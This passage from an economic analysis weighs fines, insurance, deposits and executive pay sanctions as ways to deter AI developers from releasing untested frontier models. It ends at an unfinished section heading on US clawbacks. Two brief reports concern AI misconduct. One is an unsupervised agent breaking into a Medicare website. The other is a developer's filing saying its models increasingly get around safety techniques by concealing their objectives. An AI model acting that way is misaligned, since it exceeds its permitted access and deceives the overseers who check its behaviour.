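Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is only partly right to argue that a minimum fine of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and discourage them from treating fines as a business cost. A developer that gains $300 million by releasing six months early, and complies after those six months, would owe about $182 million if a court imposed only the minimum, and would still profit.

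The next table applies each penalty to the example, assuming that turnover reaches $100 billion and that the developer commits one violation lasting all six years and pays at the end. The six-year duration inflates the daily penalties, since a developer could usually stop them sooner by testing or registering its model.

| Penalty | Most owed in year six | Value at release if certain | Chance of payment needed to deter |
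|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 7% cap | $7 billion | $3 billion | 10% |
| House bill, $2 million a day | $4.4 billion | $1.9 billion | 16% |
| GDPR, 4% cap | $4 billion | $1.7 billion | 17% |
| AI Act, 3% cap | $3 billion | $1.3 billion | 23% |
| 2025 bill, minimum of $1 million a day | $2.2 billion | $950 million | 32% |
| Schatz–Warner bill, $250,000 a day | $548 million | $237 million | Does not deter |
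| New York, later violations | $3 million | $1.3 million | Does not deter |
| California | $1 million | $0.4 million | Does not deter |

The EU has also adopted a daily penalty for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) allows up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover for each day. For a firm with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day, eleven times the maximum for one violation in the Schatz–Warner bill. The payments can force a developer to hand over documents or correct a system. But they run from a date that the AI Office sets in a decision, not from the release, so they do not recover anything the developer earned before the decision.

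### Australia's choice

On 10 November 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that frontier AI companies could face criminal charges for failing to prevent harmful conduct. The government acted after an unsupervised OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without compromising personal data. The government has not yet set the size of any fines, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026). Olivia Shen, a national security expert, expects it to use its planned fines for social media companies, which go up to A$109.2 million, as a benchmark.

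Even if an Australian dollar were worth as much as an American one, the fine would be about half a percent of the developer's $20 billion turnover. At a 10% chance of having to pay it, the developer's expected cost would be at most $11 million.

Shen describes the government's dilemma, in which a lower maximum would look too lenient while a much higher one could drive away investment. Companies can leave a small market more easily than a large one, which limits any penalty based on worldwide turnover. A company stays in a country only while the business there is worth more than the penalties it expects, so a possible fine far larger than the local market is worth may lead the company to withdraw instead of testing for longer. The EU can threaten larger fines because its market is worth more.

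The article adds that technology companies have paid sums of around A$2 billion for breaking EU data protection rules and absorbed the loss. Meta's €1.2 billion fine is about that size, but Meta had not paid it by April 2026.

### How close real fines come to the cap

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion in fines since the GDPR took effect in 2018, and nine of the ten largest were imposed on big technology companies. The table compares four large fines, converted at the exchange rates of the time, with the revenue each group reported for the financial year before the decision.

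| Fine | Group revenue in the preceding year | Fine as a share of revenue | Fine as a share of the 4% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, €1.2 billion, 2023 | $116.6 billion | 1.1% | 28% |
| WhatsApp (Meta), €225 million, 2021 | $86 billion | 0.3% | 8% |
| Amazon, €746 million, 2021 | $386 billion | 0.2% | 6% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft), €310 million, 2024 | $245 billion | 0.1% | 3% |

The largest GDPR fine so far, which the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta, was little more than a quarter of the maximum possible in that case. All GDPR fines in almost eight years add up to less than twice that maximum.

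Legislators intend the maximum for the worst violations, so small fractions are not necessarily a sign of weakness. But a company that wants to predict its fine should multiply the cap by the fraction authorities usually impose. If the Commission fined the developer in the example 28% of its cap, the expected cost would fall from $130 million to $36 million. At Amazon's 6%, it would be less than $8 million.

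Authorities have imposed the GDPR's maximum fine on at least one AI company, Clearview. Greece, Italy and France each fined it €20 million, the fixed amount that serves as the maximum when 4% of a company's revenue is less than that. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, which is below the fixed amount.

It is much harder to tell whether these fines changed what companies do. DLA Piper reports that European companies and public bodies notified regulators of 443 data breaches a day in the latest year, 22% more than the year before, while the yearly total of fines stayed at about €1.2 billion. The increase in notifications could equally mean that the fines aren't working, that there were more cyberattacks, or that more companies obeyed the duty to report.

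Repeat fines are also weak evidence of whether fines deter. Ireland has fined Meta's companies repeatedly since 2021, but this doesn't show that Meta failed to learn from the first fine. The violations behind the token and scraping fines mostly date from 2018 and 2019, before Meta knew how large the first fine would be. A useful study would compare conduct before and after a fine, both at the fined company and at companies that weren't fined, as Shimshack and Ward did for paper mills. Nobody collects comparable data on how companies handle personal information or test AI systems.

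### If revenue has no fixed relation to harm

The economic objection to these fines is that harm doesn't depend on revenue. Suppose two developers each release a system with a 10% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. One has a turnover of $1 billion and the other $100 billion. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the first up to about $30 million and the second up to about $3 billion, although the harm is the same. If their gains are also the same, the same penalty would deter both.

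Turnover is easy to check, so an authority that bases fines on it doesn't have to spend years arguing about how much profit a company would otherwise have made. Turnover is also loosely related to both harm and gain, since a company with more customers can hurt more people and usually earns more from each month's lead over competitors. This relation fails for a large group with a small AI unit and for a start-up whose model millions of people use for free. Both reasons are better than the usual one, that a large company won't notice a small fine. Becker's condition gives that argument little support, because a company that weighs each decision separately compares the fine with the gain from that decision, however rich it is.

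The objection is stronger against a fine set at a fixed percentage of turnover than against a cap. With a cap, an authority can base the fine on harm or gain and use turnover only to limit it, which works if the limit is high enough. In the example, the harm is $5 billion and the cap at release is $600 million, so the Commission could not impose a fine equal to the harm even if it measured the harm perfectly.

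Since 2022, Australia's privacy law has set the maximum penalty for a serious violation at the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company obtained. A court can use 30% of the company's turnover during the violation instead, but only if it can't work out the benefit. A start-up with few sales would therefore still face a high maximum if its violation was very profitable.

A fine of three times the benefit may still be too small to deter a violation. In the example, that fine is $900 million, which deters only if the chance of paying it is above one in three. If the developer would pay six years later and discounts at 15%, the chance has to be above 77%. A legislature that expects to catch one violator in ten, and to collect after the same delay, would need a multiple of more than twenty.

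## Penalties larger than the firm can pay

Many AI companies could not pay a $5 billion penalty. Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the penalty it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a penalty larger than such a company's assets deters it no more than a penalty equal to them. A person with $30,000 behaves the same way whether an accident would make him liable for $30,000 or $100,000, because he would lose everything either way.

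Let y be a company's assets, h the harm it could cause, x the cost of the care it takes, and p(x) the chance of harm, which falls as care rises. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. The company instead minimizes x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it gains less from extra care than society does and takes too little care. It may also enter a business it should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

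Suppose the developer in the invented example has $2 billion in assets. Even if the $5 billion penalty follows the harm immediately and with certainty, the developer can lose at most $2 billion. A 10% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $200 million, which is less than the $300 million gain, so it releases early. If it still holds the $300 million when the penalty arrives, the expected loss rises to $230 million, which is still less than the gain. It would wait only if it had at least $2.7 billion before the release.

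Raising the penalty, even to $50 billion, would not stop this developer from releasing early, so neither interest nor the harm-over-probability rule can deter it.

The choice between strict liability and negligence can change what a somewhat richer company does. Suppose the developer has $3.5 billion, and testing would cut the risk from 10% to 3% instead of removing it. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $350 million if it releases now and $405 million if it tests first ($300 million in lost profit plus a 3% chance of losing everything). It releases now, although testing would leave society $50 million better off. Under negligence, a developer that tested would owe nothing, so testing would cost it only $300 million. That is less than the $350 million it expects to lose by releasing now, so it tests. Shavell proves more generally that a company with limited assets takes proper care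 more often under negligence. But negligence only helps if courts can tell which tests a careful company would have run. The developer with $2 billion would release early under either rule.

### What delay does to a company's assets

If the developer reinvested its $2 billion at 15% a year, it would have $4.6 billion in year six. At its own discount rate, losing that sum then is as bad as losing $2 billion now, so the delay alone would not weaken the threat. But few companies keep all their money for six years. The table shows the developer's expected loss if it moved some of the money or paid it to shareholders before the ruling.

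| What the developer does before the ruling in year six | Assets left | Expected cost at release |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything at 15% | $4.6 billion | $200 million |
| Pays all its earnings to shareholders | $2 billion | $86 million |
| Also pays out half of its original assets | $1 billion | $43 million |
| Puts the system in a subsidiary that holds $200 million | $200 million | $9 million |

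A 10% yearly chance of failing could cut each figure by almost half.

American law lets creditors reverse some payments that left a company unable to meet its debts. It is hard to prove that a dividend did this if it was paid before anyone knew of the harm, when the company looked healthy. If the company goes bankrupt, lenders who hold its equipment as security usually collect first, and fines that don't compensate anyone rank behind ordinary debts. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, said of oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) that if the money is gone, there is none left to collect.

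A company that never had the money to pay needs a different remedy from one that has moved it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell AI legal advice as a classic judgment-proof case, because a serious mistake could cost users far more than the company owns. Someone else has to cover the harm such a company causes. DuPont, by contrast, was rich when it put its Teflon business into a separate company in 2015. When a company moves its assets, the law has to reach them where they went or keep them from being moved in the first place. Courts struggle to tell the two cases apart, because healthy companies also pay dividends and set up subsidiaries.

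Both cases differ from never being caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that researchers had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. A larger penalty can make up for violators who escape, but it has no effect on a company that has already lost everything.

### Whether AI developers could pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could pay the $5 billion penalty 26 times.

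Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its ability to pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The company records a higher cost for the notes when its value rises, but pays out no cash.

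Anthropic's spending commitments matter more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that they total $895.4 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic's cash covers about a seventh of the $895.4 billion, and the company can expect to pay most of the rest from future sales. If a disaster stopped those sales, suppliers and landlords would compete with victims for the same cash.

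Even Anthropic is judgment-proof against a large enough harm. Suppose an early release has a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, instead of a 10% chance of causing $5 billion. The expected harm is still $500 million. But a company with $131 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is about $66 million. That is less than the $300 million it gains by releasing early, so it releases early.

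A company with little cash may still have a high market value. Suppose investors value the developer with $2 billion in assets at $50 billion. It could sell $5 billion in new shares to pay the penalty, as long as investors still thought the business was worth much more than $5 billion. If customers left after the disaster and the company's value fell to $1 billion, nobody would invest $5 billion to pay the penalty.

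A company's high valuation is poor security for victims, but the prospect of losing it can still deter recklessness. Owners who see a 10% chance of their $50 billion company falling to $1 billion expect to lose $4.9 billion, far more than the $300 million gain. This works only if investors connect the harm to the company while the present owners still hold their shares. If nobody traces the cause for three years, the owners can sell at full price before then. The prospect of a loss also won't deter owners who believe waiting would be just as dangerous because a rival would take the market.

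### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, full coverage for the $5 billion harm would cost the $2 billion developer $500 million, including $300 million for losses the developer could never be made to pay. A law would therefore have to require the insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues in its discussion of frontier AI.

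Compulsory insurance could also solve much of the problem of delay. The same paper notes that premiums "draw the expected losses forward". An insurer that expects a 10% chance of paying $5 billion in year six, and invests the premium in government bonds at 5.06%, would charge about $372 million plus its costs and profit. If the developer must pay the premium before the release, its own 15% discount rate no longer matters. The premium exceeds the $300 million it would gain, so it waits.

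This works only if the premium is lower for a developer that tests. If the insurer can't observe testing, it charges the same price either way, and a fully insured developer loses nothing by skipping the tests. Insurance then encourages early release. A developer with $4 billion and no insurance would wait, because it would expect to lose $400 million by releasing now, but with full cover at a fixed price it would release early. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant and then spends less on inspections and training.

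An insurer can easily check whether a developer ran tests, but checking whether the tests were any good is much harder. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly warns that insurance could make companies careless unless liability depends on verified safeguards.

There is good evidence that compulsory insurance works in an industry that insurers understand. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

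The same rule might move AI development towards the largest companies, which could be safer but would leave fewer competitors. Insurers also knew far more about oil wells in 2001 than they know about AI disasters now. Texas has not eliminated the problem, though it collects bonds from drillers before they start work, in amounts that depend on how many wells a company has. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies went bankrupt in one year. An advocate quoted in the article expected taxpayers to pay to plug them.

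Companies also can't insure against criminal fines and certain civil penalties, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, so an insurance mandate would mainly secure damages for victims. Shavell adds that a mandate is less useful when the victims are the company's own customers, who can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous. It makes more sense for harm to bystanders, such as people hurt by a weapon that a criminal designed with the company's AI system.

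Some insurers, including Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, sell policies written for AI liability, according to *Acting with AI*. Others have limited their exposure. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

Semafor reported in October 2025 that insurers could not provide enough cover for AI companies' risks, and that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds. The article compares this to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lacked past data and lost heavily, then raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better risk models. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because narrower policies exclude the losses that an insurance mandate is meant to cover.

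Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company has also given uncapped indemnities, promising to cover other parties' losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A law requiring $1 trillion of insurance would in practice ban the product.

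### Deposits and parent companies' guarantees

A government could instead take a deposit from the firm before release, much as Tan proposed for a race between two countries, and keep it if the system does harm. The firm then can't pay that money out as dividends.

A deposit is expensive even if it is returned in full. If the developer in the example deposited $3 billion for six years, earned 5.06% on it and discounted at 15%, it would lose about $1.3 billion in present value. Requiring a deposit for every release would impose that cost even on developers that had tested thoroughly. If only untested releases required a deposit, $630 million would be enough to deter them, and the developer with $2 billion could afford it.

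A bank guarantee, like the one that the Rome court required from OpenAI, would tie up less cash.

A minimum asset requirement has a similar drawback to a large deposit. In an example adapted from Shavell, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Some firms would gain $15 million from the activity and others only $5 million. Requiring $50 million in assets deters the firms that would gain $5 million, but it also excludes a firm with $20 million in assets that would gain $15 million and should go ahead because its gain exceeds the expected harm. If the law required insurance instead, that firm could pay the $10 million premium and enter. Insurance is therefore better when care makes little difference to the risk. When care matters a lot and insurers can't observe it, a minimum asset requirement can work better because it leaves the firm's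 own money at stake.

A parent company's guarantee works if the parent has enough money and can see what its subsidiary is doing. If a group with $300 billion owned the $2 billion developer and had to pay the whole $5 billion promptly, it would expect to lose $500 million from an early release and would insist on the tests. Without a rule requiring this, American courts rarely make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. But holding a parent liable gives it a reason to keep less capital or to invest without taking control.

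Anthropic's share structure shows how hard it could be to find the right guarantor. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that has no votes. They may have plenty of money, but those shares don't let them demand more testing. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company that holds one special share with no right to profits, so a guarantee from that company might be worth very little.

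### How nuclear law combines a cap with compulsory cover

Nuclear power has had the same problem since the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident and companies would not build reactors without protection from liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry pays for an accident but requires the money to be available. An operator has to buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

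Many other countries follow nuclear treaties from the 1960s that hold the operator liable without fault, limit the amount and require insurance up to the limit. Japan set no limit on liability but required operators to have only ¥120 billion of cover. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, compensation came to more than ¥10 trillion, and the operator, TEPCO, could pay it only with money from the state.

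The American arrangement is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. An operator responsible for a $10 billion accident contributes the same amount per reactor to the second layer as every careful operator, and pays it over several years. Because operators share these payments, they have a reason to watch each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute that inspects their plants. But to keep reactors safe, regulators license each plant before it opens and inspect it while it runs, rather than relying on liability.

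The Illinois bill would protect AI developers from liability without requiring the insurance that nuclear operators have to buy. A closer copy of the nuclear system might require five leading developers to agree to pay $10 billion each if any one of them caused a disaster. That would raise $50 billion, ten times the harm in the invented example. Electricity companies can usually keep selling power after an accident at someone else's plant, but a large AI disaster could frighten customers and investors away from all five developers at once, just when they had to pay.

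### When nobody is left to collect

Some AI disasters could be so large that no court, victim or insurer would remain. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan reports.

Tan argues that liability can still deter such a disaster, because the fault that would cause it could also cause a smaller one that courts would punish. A developer that tests to avoid the smaller penalty would also reduce the larger risk. But the penalty for the smaller disaster would have to be enormous to account for both. Suppose an early release also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilization, and society values that loss at $10 trillion, which is probably far too low. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the smaller disaster has a 10% chance of happening, a court would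 have to add $100 billion to its penalty to charge the developer for that expected harm. The developer with $2 billion would ignore almost all of it.

Insurance fails for the same reason. An insurer with $20 billion in capital can't lose more than $20 billion, so it has no reason to charge for the rest of a $1 trillion loss. It also has no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody could make a claim. Its premiums would leave out the worst outcomes, even if the law required full cover.

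A government can avoid this by penalizing the untested release itself, as with the shipper's substandard tank. A certain and immediate fine of just over $300 million would deter the developer in the example, and the developer could pay it. A fine in year six would have to be $694 million, which the developer could pay only if it still had that much left. The government could also refuse permission to release until the tests were complete, which would work however little the developer owned. Shavell notes that safety rules depend on how well the regulator can write them, and that they don't charge a company for the harm it may still cause after obeying them.

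Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Such checks may not always detect the danger, however. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline.

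## Personal liability of executives

A fine that bankrupts a company may cost the person who approved the release nothing. Suppose the chief executive of the developer in the invented example earns an extra $1 million if the company releases now instead of testing for six months. The $5 billion penalty would fall on the company's shareholders and lenders. By year six she may have collected her bonus, sold her shares and moved to another job. In DuPont's case, Shapira and Zingales found that 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired by the time the press took serious notice of the company's pollution in 2003.

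Shareholders who expect to bear a heavy penalty have a reason to write an executive's contract so that she loses money too. But they may not know what she is doing, or they may also want the AI system released early.

### Forms of personal sanction

A personal fine is the simplest sanction, but someone else may pay it. Companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal losses, and they buy insurance for losses they can't cover themselves. Regulators can forbid both, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does for the fines it imposes on financial firms' staff. Even if the executive pays the fine herself, it has to be large to deter her. If she has a 10% chance of paying in year six and discounts at 15% a year, it takes a fine of about $23.1 million to outweigh her $1 million gain.

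Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence, and the threat of prison applies even to an executive who has little money. But prosecutors usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the executive knew, which protects one who avoids reading risk reports. American food and drug law removes that protection. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem.

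A ban from office takes away an executive's future earnings, so its effect depends on how long she plans to work. Suppose she earns $5 million a year and plans to work for fifteen more years. A ban in year six would cost her nine years' pay, worth $10.3 million when discounted to the release date. A 10% chance of losing that is worth slightly more than her $1 million gain. The ban would cost her nothing if she planned to retire in year six.

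The remaining sanctions affect the executive's pay. A company can defer a bonus, promising it now and paying it years later. Deferral lets the company cancel the bonus if bad news arrives before payment, though it takes nothing away by itself. A clawback makes her return pay she has already received, so the company may have to sue her for money she has spent.

### A year-six sanction on $20 million of pay

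Now suppose the executive has $20 million of pay that the company will take back if an authority rules that she skipped the tests. Whenever harm occurs, the ruling follows in year six. If the company can take back the pay for only three years, the ruling comes too late to cost her anything. With an eight-year window, she has a 10% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $2 million. That is twice her gain, but at a 15% discount rate it is worth only $0.86 million at release, so she releases. She would wait if her discount rate were below 12.2%.

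The effect of cancelling a payment also depends on when it was due. If the company has promised the $20 million for year eight, a cancellation in year six takes away money she would not have received for another two years. The next table assumes that investigators trace the harm to the company 2.7 years after release, as in the earlier example built from the Irish cases.

| How the company takes the $20 million | Expected cost to her at release |
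|---|---|
| Three-year clawback window | $0 |
| Eight-year clawback window, repaid in year six | $0.86 million |
| Same, with 5.06% yearly interest | $1.16 million |
| Due in year eight, then cancelled | $0.65 million |
| Same, with 5.06% yearly interest | $0.97 million |
| Due in year four, frozen in year 2.7 and later cancelled | $1.14 million |

The four-year deferral deters her, unlike the eight-year one, even though the ruling arrives in year six in both cases. Freezing the money as soon as an investigation starts makes her miss a payment she expected in year four. But this depends on early discovery. If investigators had only a 70% chance of tracing the harm within four years, her expected cost would fall to $0.80 million.

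### How long to defer pay

A company that can't see whether its executive is being careful has to wait for evidence. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, worked out how long it should wait to pay her. In their model, a manager makes one hidden choice between a careful action, which she would rather avoid, and a careless one. Evidence about her choice then arrives over time. The company can make her pay depend on everything it has seen, but it can't take money from her. She is also more impatient than the company, so deferring her pay is costly, because the company must promise her a larger sum to make up for the wait.

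If the manager is risk neutral, the company should pay a bonus only when the evidence of care is as strong as possible, and on no more than two dates. For a possibly dangerous release, the best evidence is a clean record, meaning that nobody has traced any harm to the release. Let I(t) measure how strongly a clean record at year t indicates care. It equals one minus the ratio of the chance that a careless manager would still have a clean record to the chance that a careful one would. I(t) never falls, because the company can always ignore later evidence.

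How long the company should wait depends on whether the manager has other job offers. If she has no good ones, *Only Time Will Tell* shows that the company should pay when the growth rate of I(t) has fallen to the gap between her discount rate and its own, Δr:

d log I(t)/dt = Δr.

In the invented example, a careful executive always keeps a clean record, because testing removes the added danger. A careless one has a 10% chance of causing harm. If investigators trace harm at a yearly rate λ, then I(t) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−λt)), and the best payment date is

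t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ/Δr).

If tracing takes five years on average (λ = 0.2) and the executive's annual discount rate is 5 percentage points above the company's, the company should pay the executive after about eight years. If tracing takes ten years on average and the gap is still 5 points, it should pay after eleven years. If tracing takes five years and the gap is 10 points, it should pay after 5.5 years.

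The bonus must also be large enough that its value to her, B, multiplied by I(t), is at least the $1 million she gives up by testing. The table shows the smallest bonus that works on each date and what it costs the company at its own discount rate.

| Year of payment | Value to her at release | Cost to the company at release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22.2 million | $25.8 million |
| 4 | $18.2 million | $22.2 million |
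| 8 | $12.5 million | $18.7 million |
| 15 | $10.5 million | $22.3 million |

A clean record over three years proves little, so a company that pays an executive's bonus at that point has to make it large. If it waits fifteen years, the bonus can be smaller, but the company has to compensate the executive for the long delay.

The company can defer pay for less time if rivals would pay the executive well, because it then has to offer her a larger package and she has more to lose. If the package has to be worth $20 million, for example, deferring all of it for 3.5 years is enough.

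The formula assumes that the executive makes one choice and can't affect the evidence, but in practice she can. If her bonus depends on a clean record for eight years, she has a reason throughout that time to postpone a safety study or discourage a worried employee from reporting a problem. She may also dislike risk, in which case the model spreads her pay over several dates and makes the later payments depend on better results.

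### When shareholders want the early release

*Only Time Will Tell* also assumes that the company wants to be careful. If the penalty comes in year six, the developer in the hypothetical example expects to gain $84 million by releasing early, so its shareholders may not want it to run the tests.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) studies banks whose shareholders take too much risk because they expect a government bailout. When a regulator forces a bank to defer bonuses, shareholders can still change the size of the bonus or pay a higher salary instead. The rule therefore acts like a tax on pay contracts. It increases care only if it adds less to the cost of contracts that encourage care than to the cost of other contracts.

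A rule that makes a bank defer a manager's pay slightly longer than it would have chosen reliably increases her care if she has good offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much her pay package must be worth, so the bank can encourage more care only by paying her later. Contracts that do so already satisfy the rule, so it raises the cost only of contracts that encourage less care. If her other offers are poor, the effect depends on how quickly evidence arrives.

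A very long minimum deferral period always reduces care, because contracts that encourage more care need larger bonuses, and larger bonuses cost more to defer. In the example above, a law requiring fifteen years of deferral would raise the cost of a contract that encourages testing from $18.7 million to $22.3 million. A contract that doesn't encourage testing needs no bonus, so its cost would not change.

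A clawback rule that covers only bonuses adds little in this model. A bank that must defer a bonus already has a reason to make it depend on the bank's survival, and it can move some of the bonus into salary. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend changing shareholders' incentives first, by making shareholders put more of their own money at risk.

AI developers compete hard for senior staff, so a moderate deferral rule might work better for them than for many banks. But a developer could easily offset the rule by paying the executive more. If a law exposes her to an expected loss of $1.14 million, the company can add $1 million to her reward for releasing early and still expect to gain $83 million. Insurance, deposits and larger penalties on the company remove its reason to do that. Companies would find it harder to compensate her for a ban or a prison sentence, though a large enough payment might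 persuade some people to risk a ban.

### Bankers' bonuses in the UK

Finance has the longest record of these sanctions. The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis. Firms have to state which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in their area.

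The UK also had unusually long deferral periods. Until October 2025, some senior managers had to wait seven years for part of their bonuses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum to four years for everyone whose decisions can put a bank at serious risk. The PRA had found that banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risky decisions within four years and less than half within three.

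The new rules reduce the pay a bank can cancel by more than the cut in deferral from seven years to four suggests. Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, the bank deferred £600,000 and, for some roles, began paying it only in year three. Under the new rules, it defers £468,000 and can start paying earlier. With equal yearly instalments, a bank that discovers a problem after three and a half years can now cancel £117,000, compared with £480,000 before for those roles.

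The PRA expects banks to stop paying deferred bonuses to anyone under investigation, and notes that they can also cut bonuses from other years. Clawback covers a longer period, which in 2021 was seven to ten years for UK banks, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. In the invented example, a bonus deferred for four years would be paid before a ruling in year six unless an investigation had started in time, but the bank could still claw it back.

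The PRA also let banks apply the shorter periods to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid. A manager who took a risk in 2023 expecting a seven-year wait for the bonus may therefore face a shorter one. Executives who expect governments to relax such rules will give even less weight to a long deferral.

### How often the UK punishes senior managers

Few investigations of senior managers end in a sanction. The FCA's figures cover 30 that it closed between 2022 and 2024. Two led to a fine or public censure, none led to a ban, and 28 ended without formal action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the regulator had opened 68 such investigations since 2017 and issued two final notices. The law firm Linklaters calculates that the FCA is investigating the holders of about 0.02% of senior manager posts at any time.

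Across all its work in the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million, or about £390,000 each on average, and seven firms a total of £122.0 million. Of the 36 enforcement operations it closed that year, 15 had lasted more than five years. Investigations closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average (HSF Kramer, 2025). The FCA has become faster in some cases. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations produced a public result within 16 months.

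The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, took almost as long as the one in the invented example. In October 2019 he approved a letter to the FCA that played down his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In May 2023 the regulator told him it had decided to fine and ban him, according to its final notice. He challenged the decision, and the Upper Tribunal, which hears such challenges, upheld the ban in June 2025. FCA (2025) reports that the tribunal agreed he had acted recklessly, and that he had no reason to expect the emails revealing the friendship to emerge.

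Staley lost far more in pay than in fines. Barclays suspended his deferred bonuses and share awards during the investigation, and after the FCA published its findings, the bank cancelled or refused £17.8 million, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Barclays chief Jes Staley banned for misleading watchdog over Epstein* (2023). The tribunal then cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because of the lost shares. Because Barclays had suspended the pay, it could still withhold it years after he approved the letter.

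The two British regulators had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. He approved the misleading letter the following year, so the fine did not make him careful with regulators.

In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of a small investment bank, £99,600, and he has challenged the decision. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* (2026) describes this as another case about failing to disclose information to regulators. The FCA acted against both chief executives for what they told or failed to tell it, which is much easier to prove than a reckless business decision.

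The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has punished executives of small firms for harmful business decisions. Toni Fox and David Price ran a company that advised clients on 1,470 pension transfers, worth over £392 million, between 2015 and 2017. Financial Institutions News' *Tribunal approves FCA decision on ban and revised penalties for pensions directors* (2025) reports that the Upper Tribunal upheld their bans and imposed substantial fines, about eight years after the advice ended.

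None of this shows whether the Senior Managers regime changed how people behave. Few sanctions could mean that managers are careful or that regulators rarely catch those who aren't. In a survey the PRA published in 2020, most firms reported better individual behaviour, but they had little reason to tell their regulator otherwise. The regime covered banks from 2016 and most other financial firms from late 2019, so researchers could compare violations in the two groups before and after each date.

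The UK government is now loosening the regime and, with the regulators, wants to halve the burden on firms. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says a decade of experience shows that several statutory requirements don't improve conduct further. The government plans to let firms appoint some senior managers without the regulators' prior approval and to remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from the statute, but the sanctions for senior managers remain. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July.

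### Clawbacks and fraud cases in the United States

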